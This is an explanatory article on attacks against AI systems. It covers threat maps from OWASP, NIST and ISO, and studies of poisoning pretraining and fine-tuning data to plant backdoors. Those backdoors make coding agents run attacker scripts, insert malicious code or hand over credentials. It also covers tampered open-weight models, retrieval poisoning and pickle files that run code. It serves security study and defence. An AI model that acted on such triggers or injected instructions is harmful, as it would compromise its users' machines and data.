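# Attacks on AI systems during development, at runtime and through use

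## What a model learns and the three ways to attack it

Attacks on AI systems are deliberate attempts to change what an AI model does, steal the model or the data behind it, or stop it from working. Some use methods that work against any computer system, such as stealing a password. Others exploit the way machine learning works. An automatic training process sets the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so an attacker who can alter those numbers, or find inputs that the model handles badly, can control the system without changing its program. Spam filters were among the first targets. Later ones include face recognition systems, chatbots and agents (AI systems whose model can trigger actions such as running commands or sending email).

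An attacker can reach a model by three routes. A development-time attack targets the data, tools, people or suppliers that produce the model. A runtime attack targets the machines and software that run the finished model. A use-time attack works through the inputs the model accepts and the outputs it returns, so it doesn't require access to the development process or the machines and software that run the model. Security engineers call the points where an attacker can reach a system its attack surface.

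### Training, weights and inference

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. For example, a very small spam filter might keep one weight for each word in its vocabulary. When an email arrives, the filter adds up the weights of the words in it to get a score s, then converts the score into a probability of spam, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The probability is one half when the score is zero, and it rises as the score rises. The filter blocks any email whose probability is above one half.

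Training sets the weights using emails that people have already sorted into spam and legitimate mail. A loss function measures how far the model's output is from the right answer. In this kind of training, the algorithm adjusts the model to make the loss as small as possible (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2025). For a filter like this one, the algorithm usually adds η(y − p) to the weight of every word in the email after each example. Here y is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail, p is the model's output, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

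Every weight starts at zero, and η is 1. The first email, "free winner", is spam. Its score is 0, p is 0.5 and y − p is 0.5, so both words' weights rise to 0.5. The second email, "free meeting", is legitimate. Its score is 0.5 and p is 0.62, so both words' weights drop by 0.62, "free" to −0.12 and "meeting" to −0.62. After two emails, "winner" raises a message's spam score and "meeting" lowers it, while "free" has little effect because it appeared in both kinds of email.

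A neural network learns on the same principle, but it has many more weights, billions in a large model, and its layers feed their results into one another. The weights determine how the network processes its input. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) begins its explanation of how AI differs from traditional software with these weights.

Inference is running the trained model on a new input to get an output. It normally reads the weights without changing them.

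### What a language model has in front of it

A language model is a neural network that works on text, which software splits into words and word fragments, called tokens. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of the computing power that goes into training it. No developer could read that much text beforehand. Developers then train the model further on ideal answers written by people and on human judgements about which of several answers is better.

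At inference the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The context window is the stretch of text the model can process at one time. In a company chatbot it usually opens with a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, followed by the user's questions and the model's earlier answers. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a financial assistant whose window contains an instruction to be concise, a question about a firm's net income, the answer, a follow-up question about cash flow, and two documents with financial results.

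Those documents are there because of retrieval-augmented generation, a common design in which software looks up relevant material and puts it in the window along with the question. The software collects the documents in advance, cuts them into chunks and indexes them, then fetches the chunks that best match each question. The user sees only the question and the answer, but the model's output also depends on all the chunks the software fetched.

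All of this material, trusted or not, reaches the model through a single channel. Vassilev and colleagues trace many security problems in language-model applications to this, and compare it to SQL injection, an old flaw in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. A sentence in a retrieved document can work as an instruction even though the operator meant the document as reference material.

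### One email, two filters

Many useful systems don't learn. An early version of the OWASP AI Exchange, an open guide to AI security from the software-security foundation OWASP, distinguishes between models that learn from data and heuristic models, which engineers build from human knowledge, for instance as a set of rules. A rule-based spam filter might block every email that contains both "free" and "winner".

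A spammer can get around that rule by writing "w1nner", or delete it after breaking into the mail server. But there is no training set to corrupt, and an administrator who suspects tampering can open the file and see that a line is missing.

After more training, the learned filter has weights of +1 for "free", +2 for "winner", −1.5 for "meeting" and −2 for "agenda". The email "free winner" scores 3, which makes it 95 per cent likely to be spam. The spammer could add "meeting" and "agenda", which would lower the score to −0.5 and let the email through. The Exchange gives this trick, choosing an email's words to avoid triggering the detector, as an example of an attack through use.

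If the filter learns from users' reports, the spammer can also open accounts and report spam as legitimate. Under the training rule above, two copies of "free winner" with the wrong label lower its score from 3 to −0.4. The same arithmetic applies to a real filter, but the spammer would need many more copies because the filter adjusts far less after each example and sees many correctly labeled ones in between.

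The spammer can also break into the server and change the stored weight for "winner" from +2 to −2, so that the original email scores −1. An administrator who opens the file will see a list of numbers, one of them with a different sign. Someone might notice the change in a list of four words, but nobody will find it by reading through billions of weights. Comparing the file's checksum, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with one saved before the attack would show that something had changed. It is debatable whether this makes learned behaviour a fundamentally different target from code, but the learned filter does give the spammer more places to attack.

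### What there is to protect

Computer security traditionally protects three properties. Confidentiality means only people with permission can read something. Integrity means nobody can alter it without permission, and availability means it works when its users need it. An AI system needs all three, but the definitions are slightly broader.

Integrity has to cover the model's behaviour as well as its files. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as interference that makes a system perform badly against its intended objectives and produce what the attacker wants. The spammer who adds "meeting agenda" violates the filter's integrity in this sense, even though the files on the server are unchanged.

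Confidentiality also takes on a broader meaning, because a model can reveal secrets in its ordinary answers. Someone who queries a medical model may be able to work out whether a particular patient's record was in the training data. If the data came from a study of a rare disease, the presence of the record is enough to reveal the patient's diagnosis. Vassilev and colleagues call this category "privacy", as researchers in the field usually do, and include in it attacks that expose the model's weights or design. Availability changes least. An attacker can flood a model with requests that take a lot of computation, or corrupt so much of its training data that the model becomes useless to everyone. Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth goal for systems that generate text or images, misuse, in which the attacker tries to get around the owner's restrictions on the output.

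The OWASP AI Exchange's *General controls* lists twelve kinds of asset that an attacker might target. One is the training data, which often contains personal or commercial information. Anyone who changes it can change the model. Another is the model's weights, which may have cost millions of dollars to produce. A thief can also experiment on the stolen copy in private until an attack works, then use that attack on the original.

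Inputs matter because people paste confidential material into them. Outputs can carry attacks. If a model's answer contains a malicious script and a website displays the answer without sanitizing it, the script may run in the reader's browser. The Exchange calls retrieved documents and the system prompt "augmentation data". They shape the model's answers much as training data does, but they sit in the live system, where an intruder can change them quickly. The list also includes test data, technical documentation, and data and models from outside suppliers.

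### The OWASP threat map

Rob van der Veer, now chief AI officer at the consultancy Software Improvement Group, founded the AI Exchange in 2022 as a guide to AI security and privacy. It took its present name a year later. According to the OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, more than 170 specialists now write the guide, which is over 300 pages long. It covers only threats to AI-specific assets and leaves ordinary targets, such as a customer database, to the many existing guides on them.

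The Exchange's threat map has three parts. Development-time threats arise while engineers collect data and train or obtain a model. Input threats come from attackers who use the model, giving it inputs and reading its outputs. The third part covers threats to a running system that do not come through use of the model. The Exchange also identifies three attacker goals across these threats, to disclose, deceive or disrupt, which correspond roughly to breaches of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

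The map sorts attacks first by the attacker's way in and then by the damage, because attacks that do similar damage can call for different defences. A thief can steal a model by reading the weights off a live server, taking them from a data scientist's files, or querying the model and reconstructing it from the answers. The owner suffers a similar loss each time, but the early version of the Exchange treats these as three separate attacks because each calls for different defences. The table below condenses the current matrix. A dash means the matrix has no AI-specific entry there.

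| What the attacker damages | Development | Runtime | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity of the model's behaviour | Poisoned training data; tampered models | Changes to the live weights | Misleading inputs; injected instructions |
| Confidentiality of training data | Leak from the engineers' systems | — | Disclosure or inference through answers |
| Confidentiality of the model | Theft from the engineers' systems | Theft from the live system | Copying through collected answers |
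| Confidentiality of inputs | — | Leak from storage, memory or network | — |
| Availability of the model | — | — | Requests that exhaust its resources |

The OWASP AI Exchange's *Development-time threats* counts both the engineering environment and the supply chain as attack surfaces during development, because data, ready-made models and software libraries often come from outside the organisation. It also notes that programmers of ordinary software normally test with fake data, whereas engineers who train a model generally need real data, so the development environment may hold an organisation's most sensitive records.

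Development does not always end when the model goes live. If a spam filter keeps learning from new spam reports, the running system holds some of its training data.

### Two ways to strike a running system

Runtime attacks and attacks through use are easy to confuse because both happen while the model is in service, and the OWASP AI Exchange uses the word "runtime" for both. Its *Input threats* gives "runtime adversarial attacks" as another name for attacks through use, and its matrix lists "model use" and "break into deployed model" together under the heading "Runtime".

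Use-time and runtime attacks differ in the access they require. In a use-time attack, the attacker needs only to put content where the model will take it in and to read what comes back. A runtime attack requires access to the memory, the stored files, the network traffic or the hardware.

A competitor who breaks into a company's production server and copies the file of weights is carrying out a runtime attack. Another competitor could pursue the same goal with a use-time attack, by opening an ordinary account, sending the model a great many questions and training a new model on the answers. The OWASP AI Exchange's *Runtime conventional security threats* distinguishes the two by calling the first a "direct" leak.

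The same distinction applies to attacks on retrieved documents. An intruder who gets into a chatbot's document database and rewrites the refund policy has made a runtime attack. If someone instead publishes a web page with instructions hidden in it, and the chatbot later fetches that page to answer another person's question, that is a use-time attack. This is true even if the attacker has never opened the chatbot, because the text arrived as input through the path the system's designers built for it.

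This distinction matters because the defences differ. Encrypting the weight file doesn't stop a competitor from copying the model's answers. Limiting the number of questions per hour can slow that copying, but it doesn't affect a thief who already has the file.

Some attacks fall near the boundary between runtime attacks and attacks through use. An attacker can sometimes learn about a model's structure, or even particular weights, by measuring its response times or its hardware's power use, and may send it ordinary inputs while doing so. The Exchange classifies these side-channel attacks as runtime attacks, which fits the definition because the information leaks through the machine's physical behaviour rather than the content of the model's answers.

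Another of the Exchange's examples is harder to classify. Someone sends a customer-support system a request that mentions an invented return policy. An agent saves a summary of the request in a shared store, and other agents then quote the policy to other customers. The Exchange lists this under runtime threats, as tampering with stored context. But the attacker only sent a message, so this looks like a use-time attack whose effects outlast the conversation.

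### From spam filters to an international standard

Researchers were working on these problems well before chatbots. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a model misjudges it. Vassilev and colleagues trace the earliest known examples to 1988. In 2004 two groups showed that such attacks defeat linear spam filters, a family that includes the small filter above. Poisoning attacks followed in 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and in 2008, against spam classification.

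In *Can machine learning be secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) classified attacks on machine learning and described a range of defences. They warned that adversaries could directly attack the algorithms whose adaptability made them attractive for filtering spam and detecting network intrusions. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* uses a division from this line of work between causative attacks, which manipulate the training data, and exploratory attacks, which exploit the trained classifier. These correspond fairly closely to poisoning during development and attacks through use. The division has no obvious place for breaking into the machine that runs the model.

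*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a paper by Huang, Joseph and colleagues that grew out of a 2010 talk, described the field as emerging. By July 2024, a single preprint server held more than 11,000 papers on the subject from the previous three and a half years, according to a taxonomy that Vassilev and colleagues wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST published this voluntary guidance in March 2025 as NIST AI 100-2, under the same title as the paper by Huang's group. The taxonomy treats predictive and generative AI separately and classifies attacks by the stage of learning and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It leaves attacks on the platforms that host models to conventional cybersecurity, so it omits much of OWASP's runtime surface.

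The international standard, ISO/IEC 27090, took longer. A joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission began work on it in 2022, according to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, an independent commentary. In April 2025 the British standards body circulated a draft with the word "guidance" in its title (BSI, *Draft ISO/IEC 27090*, 2025). ISO/IEC (2026) published the first edition on 14 October 2026 without that word, as *Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems*. It is for organisations of any size that develop or use AI.

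The AI Exchange says it contributed 70 pages to the standard, and van der Veer has worked on both, so any agreement between the Exchange and the standard is weak evidence that either has the categories right. According to ISO27001security, the standard covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, including poisoning, evasion, model theft and prompt injection, and spends about a page on the consequences, detection and mitigation of each. The site mainly criticises the standard for concentrating on deliberate attacks by capable adversaries and largely disregarding accidents, design flaws and threats from an organisation's own staff.

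## Development-time attack by poisoned training documents

Data poisoning means planting or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. For example, a spammer might report spam as legitimate. This makes the spam filter worse for everyone, so somebody will probably notice. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which can be a word, phrase or string of characters the attacker chooses. It is harder to spot because the model works normally without the trigger.

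Language models are vulnerable to this attack because most of the text for pretraining, the first stage of training, comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier work assumed that an attacker would control a fixed share of that text. One experiment used 0.1 per cent, which would mean 260 million poisoned tokens for a model trained on 260 billion. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker may need only a roughly fixed number of documents, regardless of how much clean text is in the training data.

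### How a model learns a trigger

Suppose a spammer adds a made-up word to the email "free winner" and gets the email into the small spam filter's training set, labeled as legitimate. The filter gives the email a spam probability of 0.95, so the training rule subtracts 0.95 from the weight of each of its three words. Training on ordinary spam soon raises the weights of "free" and "winner" back to +1 and +2. But no ordinary email contains the made-up word, so its weight stays 0.95 lower.

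The spammer then repeats the trick, and each time ordinary spam restores the weights of the other two words. After the fourth poisoned email, the made-up word has a weight of about −3.2. The filter still blocks "free winner", which scores 3, but the same email with the made-up word added scores −0.2 and gets through. The spammer needs four poisoned emails whether the filter trains on a thousand ordinary emails in between or a million.

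Poisoning a language model works on a similar principle, although the model has no separate weight for each word, and training on clean text can weaken an association even if the trigger never appears in that text. In each poisoned document, the trigger comes just before the behaviour the attacker wants, so training to predict the next token makes that behaviour more likely after the trigger. Very little of the clean text trains the model to respond differently to the trigger.

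Ordinary testing misses the backdoor because the test questions don't contain the trigger. Souly and colleagues ran one of their poisoned models and its clean original through eight standard benchmarks, and no score differed by more than one percentage point. A tester could try to guess the trigger, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^15 different strings of three tokens. Guessing a similar string may not help either, because the models usually ignored strings that resembled the trigger when the team tested them.

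### The experiment with 250 documents

Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and dataset size. For each combination, they planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data, and they ran every version three times with different random seeds.

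The hidden behaviour was to produce gibberish. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The team scattered these documents at random through the training data. To test a model, they had it continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results, a measure of unpredictability that is high for gibberish. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

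The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones, but this gave them no visible protection. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

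Two further sets of experiments suggest that the result isn't limited to gibberish. In one, researchers took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 per cent. The attack success rate, here the share of triggered outputs that switched language, depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on so far.

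The other set concerned fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The team fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1, in its version with 8 billion parameters, so that it would refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data a hundredfold hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They fitted the formula

success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

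where n is the total number of examples and β the number of poisoned ones. By this formula, an attacker who wants an 80 per cent success rate needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit the same points, so the exact numbers mean little. But the flatness of the curve matches what they saw in pretraining.

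If this holds for larger models, poisoning gets easier as datasets grow, because the attacker has more places to plant the same amount of text. However, 13 billion parameters is small for a commercial model, and gibberish is a nuisance rather than a serious threat. The team chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests can't be measured at that stage, because the model hasn't yet learned to refuse them.

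Further clean training also weakened the backdoors. The language-switching backdoor faded slowly over at least 1,700 steps of clean pretraining, and its rate of decline depended on how the team had distributed the poison across the training batches. When they placed all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. In a test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 corrective examples cut the success rate to below 30 per cent.

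That last test favoured the defender. The corrective examples were German questions with English answers, which directly countered the hidden behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't target it this way. Still, Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic training from start to finish.

### From gibberish to commands

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did demonstrate one in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, with poison making up 0.1 per cent of the total. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that writes terminal commands. This took three stages: imitation of good answers, training on human preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for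 completing terminal tasks.

The hidden behaviour was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. Since the attacker can rewrite the script at any time, one fixed command would give continued access to the victim's machine.

The team compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string, which an attacker would have to place where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name. Someone working at that company would type such paths anyway, so the attacker would not have to do anything after planting the poisoned documents.

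They also compared two kinds of poisoned document. Some imitated a conversation in which an assistant answers the trigger with the malicious command. The others looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a manual page or forum answer, and stated the link between trigger and command. A commercial language model wrote all of them, covering thousands of topics in dozens of styles. This variety was meant to make the association carry over to new situations.

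The stated facts worked far better, especially with the ordinary file paths. With this combination, the finished agents with 4 billion parameters produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of the 995 test requests. The command appeared in 50.9 per cent of all outputs.

The first figure is more relevant to a company whose staff use the agent all day, because the attacker needs to get in only once. The second is closer to the risk of a single request. Both are averages over three training runs, in which the single-try rate ranged from 37.2 to 61.8 per cent. The gap between the two figures also shows that the risk varies between requests. If every request had a 50.9 per cent chance of setting off the backdoor on each try, practically all would have done so within 32 tries, so some must have set it off rarely or never.

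Larger models were more vulnerable. The 32-try rate rose from 13.1 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9 per cent at 1.7 billion, and the single-try rate rose from 0.7 to 10.9 per cent. The averages show a clear trend, but the 32-try rates of the three runs at the middle size ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 per cent, so any one model could be far from that trend.

The other combinations were much weaker. With the rare string, the largest agents produced the command at least once in 32 tries for 10.5 per cent of requests, and in 1.8 per cent of single tries. The imitation conversations reached 3.2 per cent in 32 tries with the file paths, and almost nothing with the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations overwrite a learned pattern of replies, while nothing in the clean training contradicts the stated "fact". This is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

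The strongest backdoor appeared more often after clean training. Straight after pretraining, the average 32-try rate at 4 billion parameters was only 30.2 per cent, because the model had not yet learned the format of requests and replies. The rate rose to 92 per cent after the first clean stage and barely changed over the next two. These poisoned agents did as well as unpoisoned ones on tests without the trigger, and after the clean training they never produced the malicious command on a standard set of 300 terminal tasks.

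At 0.1 per cent of 100 billion tokens, the attacker has to plant 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times as many as in the experiment with 250 documents. Hu and colleagues therefore tested lower rates. The lowest at which any attack still worked was 0.0005 per cent, or about 500,000 tokens. That is close to the 420,000 tokens that were enough to make a model produce gibberish, but the result was very different.

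| Experiment | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Share of training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues: gibberish, 13 billion parameters | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Worked in every run |
| Hu and colleagues: command, file-path trigger, 4 billion parameters | about 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | 92.7% in 32 tries; 50.9% in one |
| Hu and colleagues: command, rare-string trigger, 4 billion parameters | 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4% in 32 tries; 0.07% in one |
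| Hu and colleagues: command, file-path trigger, 4 billion parameters | 250 | about 50,000 | 0.00005% | 0% |

The 1.4 per cent figure comes from a single training run with the weaker trigger. A run with 20 times as much poison gave only 0.8 per cent, so neither number is precise. With 250 documents, the attack failed completely in all five runs that Hu and colleagues tried, across three model sizes.

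The two studies are compatible because they tested different things. The first measured a crude behaviour before any clean fine-tuning, while the second measured an exact command after three stages of it. The triggers also differed, as did the documents, which averaged 1,680 tokens in the first study and about 200 in the second. Nobody can say which difference accounts for the gap in results, but it would be a mistake to quote 250 documents as the number needed for any backdoor in any model.

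### Getting text into a training set

Both teams put their documents directly into the training data. A real attacker has to publish the text, wait for a crawler to collect it, and hope it passes the developer's filters.

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued in 2023 that poisoning training documents was practical, and described two ways to do it. The first exploits large datasets that contain only web addresses, not the pages. When a listed domain expires, an attacker can buy it and put up new content, which everyone who later downloads the dataset will collect. The second is to edit Wikipedia shortly before someone takes a snapshot of it. According to Souly and colleagues, Carlini's group estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's tokens.

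Wikipedia, however, supplies only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset, according to Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They studied an attack that reaches far more of the web through the comment sections of ordinary websites, where software can post automatically.

They began with 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies most of the text in many training sets, and found comments on 3.4 per cent of them. Then they replaced real comments in their copies of the pages with planted ones and ran these through the steps that produce Dolma 3. The software that turns web pages into plain text kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments. Of the pages that still contained one, 5.5 per cent passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying the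 three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

An attacker who picked pages at random would have to try about 190,000 to get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset, but most of those pages have no comment section. By the same calculation, an attacker who targeted only pages with comment sections would need about 6,300 comments, provided that the crawler visits those pages. Automated posting could easily produce that many.

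The estimate has some weak points. To avoid harming real websites, the team posted comments only on test sites they had set up, and many real sites block automated posting in ways that a saved copy of the page doesn't reveal. They also studied only one set of filters. More importantly, their planted comments averaged 37.5 words, far fewer than the documents in the gibberish experiment, so 250 comments may not be enough to poison a model.

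Graf and colleagues also tested whether such comments change a model. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text containing short exchanges that favoured one of two rival companies. The attack aimed to shift the model's preferences everywhere, so it used no trigger. With 0.1 per cent of tokens poisoned, the largest model preferred the attacker's company in 71.5 per cent of comparisons, against 52.5 per cent for a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean data removed most of the effect, leaving the figures at 54.0 and 51.3 per cent.

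In these experiments, larger models kept less of the poison's effect after clean training, but in those of Hu and colleagues they kept more. One possible reason is that a general preference affects answers to ordinary questions, where fine-tuning can correct it, whereas a backdoor stays inactive during fine-tuning. The two sets of experiments also differed in their models, poison and fine-tuning, and no experiment has yet separated these possible causes.

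In January 2026 a group publicly launched Poison Fountain, a campaign that asks website owners to hide links to poisoned data in their pages for AI companies' crawlers to follow. The data is mainly code with logic errors and other bugs, and the group's stated aim is to damage AI systems in general, without relying on a particular trigger. Landymore (2026) reported in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that some members are said to work for large American AI companies. It was unclear how many websites would take part, or whether AI companies could easily filter out the data.

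Another campaign has fooled AI products through the web pages they retrieve rather than through their training. According to Exame's *Ele criou um fórum no Reddit para sabotar o negócio bilionário* (2026), a Reddit forum devoted to misleading AI systems had 34,000 users by August. In June, the AI answers of the search engine DuckDuckGo presented as fact a story from the forum that Donald Trump had died. The system had fetched and summarised the forum's posts and a fake local news site. This kind of attack, poisoned retrieval, works within days and stops working when the pages disappear. The incident is not evidence that anyone has poisoned a commercial model's weights.

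### Filters and provenance records

Developers already filter web text heavily, mostly to improve its quality. The 5.5 per cent figure means that the filters removed about 94.5 per cent of pages with planted comments, but they also removed nearly 93 per cent of similar pages with genuine comments. They mostly rejected pages for other reasons, such as language or format, and the poison made little difference. An attacker can make up for such losses by posting more comments.

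Deduplication, the removal of repeated documents, made no difference in the same tests. This is unsurprising if the software compares whole documents, because the same comment on two websites is part of two different pages. Deduplication would probably also miss poison like that of Hu and colleagues, who varied the topic and style of every document.

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but kept about two thirds of the false claims about companies. This is a problem for defenders because the strongest agent backdoors came from documents that stated a false fact in normal prose. Nobody has tested rewriting on those documents, but they are much more like the false claims it kept than the text it removed.

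Filters that search for harmful content can also miss poisoned examples. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, fine-tuned models on datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. A few of the examples paired a harmful question ending in a trigger word with an answer that was only a single word of agreement. About 50 of these were enough that the Llama models, when given a new harmful question containing the trigger, often agreed and then gave a harmful answer, with a success rate of up to about 80 per cent. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually produced the one word and stopped. A filter that checks only the answers would find nothing wrong with this data. One that also checks the questions might, but safety training normally includes harmful questions paired with refusals, so the questions alone wouldn't reveal which examples were poisoned.

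Another approach is to use provenance records, which show where each document came from, when the crawler collected it and, ideally, who could have edited it. Graf and colleagues propose using this information to treat comments separately from a page's main text, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare copies of a page from different dates to find new text by users. They did not test any of these methods. Treating comments separately would directly address their own attack, but it would also lose a lot of genuine discussion.

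None of the three would stop an attacker who owns the website. For expired domains, a developer can store a checksum of each page alongside its address and reject any page that has changed. This catches changes made after the list was compiled, but not pages that were already malicious when the crawler first found them. A developer who discovers one poisoned document can also use these records to find everything else from the same source. But deleting those documents doesn't remove the behaviour from a model already trained on them, and retraining a large model from scratch is very expensive.

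### Detecting a backdoor in a finished model

Someone who downloads a finished model usually can't inspect its training data, and even the developer may have missed poisoned documents. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to detect or disable a backdoor in the model itself. Souly and colleagues sort these methods into five groups.

The simplest methods scan each input for unusual text, such as strings to which a language model assigns very low probability. These scanners raise many false alarms because real text is full of misspellings, codes and names, and they would miss a trigger that is an ordinary file path. Other methods alter the input to try to break the trigger, but they work poorly when the trigger is part of the input's meaning. For example, an agent needs a file's path to edit the file, so scrambling the path would also spoil the task.

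The remaining methods inspect or retrain the model. Some search for an input that causes suspicious behaviour and try to reconstruct the trigger from it. Some compare the model's internal patterns with those of models known to be clean or backdoored. Others retrain the model on clean data, sometimes after removing neurons that look suspicious. Souly and colleagues note that this can fail on large models. The agent experiments support this, since the backdoor persisted through three stages of clean training.

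Neither Souly's team nor Hu's ran a detector on its poisoned models, so their experiments don't show how often one would find these backdoors. Even a model that passes a scan could have a backdoor, because cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, it is possible to build backdoors that no efficient test will find.

For agents, Hu and colleagues favour a more practical defence, which is to check what the agent is about to do. Whatever the trigger was, a malicious command can cause harm only if it runs. The operator can confine the agent to a sandbox (an isolated environment with few permissions), allow only approved commands, or require a person to confirm risky ones. Such a check can easily recognise a command that downloads an unknown script and immediately runs it. A backdoored coding agent that adds a subtle security flaw to the program it is writing would be much harder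 to catch, because writing code is what it is supposed to do. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoned pretraining data could cause such behaviour.

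## Development-time attack by tampered models and packages

Most organisations download a finished language model, along with the software to run it, rather than train one from scratch. This exposes them to supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with something a supplier provides and the victim unknowingly installs it. Open-weight models are easy to tamper with because their developers publish the weights. An attacker can download a model, fine-tune it and republish it, without having to plant documents on the web and wait for a crawler to collect them.

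### Ten poisoned examples

Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer who also works for the security company Semgrep, built such a model in an experiment that Digital Trends reported in July 2026. She first made a harmless change, fine-tuning an open-weight model to swap JavaScript coding conventions even when the user told it not to. When that worked, she tried to add a backdoor, and after ten poisoned examples the model reliably wrote code with a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The whole process took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones, as Hu and colleagues also found with their agents.

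Ten examples is far fewer than the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed to make a model produce gibberish, but the tasks were different. Their documents had to take effect among billions of tokens of clean text, whereas someone who fine-tunes a finished model chooses all the data for that stage and can stop as soon as the attack works. The model could also already write code, so the examples probably only had to shift it slightly towards a bad coding practice.

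Digital Trends did not name the model, give a success rate or explain how Paxton-Fear tested it, so it is unclear what success rate "reliably" means. Semgrep's essay from that month, *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), makes a general argument about trust in models and doesn't describe the experiment. The reported work covers only making the model. An attacker would still have to persuade people to download it, and Semgrep says there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model.

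In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher fine-tuned five open-weight models to insert a malicious payload whenever a user asked for a change to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. All outputs for kernel tasks contained the payload, and the models behaved normally on every other task the researcher tried. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to put a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model. When the company ran the model in a coding agent and gave it the backdoor's trigger, the model handed over the project's credentials, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026).

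The idea dates back to at least February 2025, when *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* described a model that adds a malicious script to the web pages it writes. Creating the backdoor took fewer than 100 training examples and 30 minutes on one graphics card.

These attacks are cheap partly because fine-tuning doesn't have to adjust every weight separately. AISLE's researcher used a common shortcut called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Suppose one layer's weights form a table W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves W alone and trains two thin tables, B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they have 131,072 numbers, less than 1 per cent as many as W. Their product has the same dimensions as W, so the attacker can add the two:

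W′ = W + BA

A file containing W′ can have exactly the same size and layout as the original.

The attacker can also publish a poisoned dataset and let the victim fine-tune a model on it. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and model files can lead to an attacker's code running through a coding agent.

### Files that run code when they load

A model file can also carry ordinary malicious code. Many model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and the loader carries them out in order. For the small spam filter, the instructions would create an empty list, add "free" with the weight +1, add "winner" with the weight +2, and so on.

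However, a pickle instruction can also make Python call almost any function. An attacker can add an instruction that runs an operating-system command, such as one that downloads and starts a program. The command runs as soon as the victim loads the file, before the filter classifies any email, and the filter may then work perfectly.

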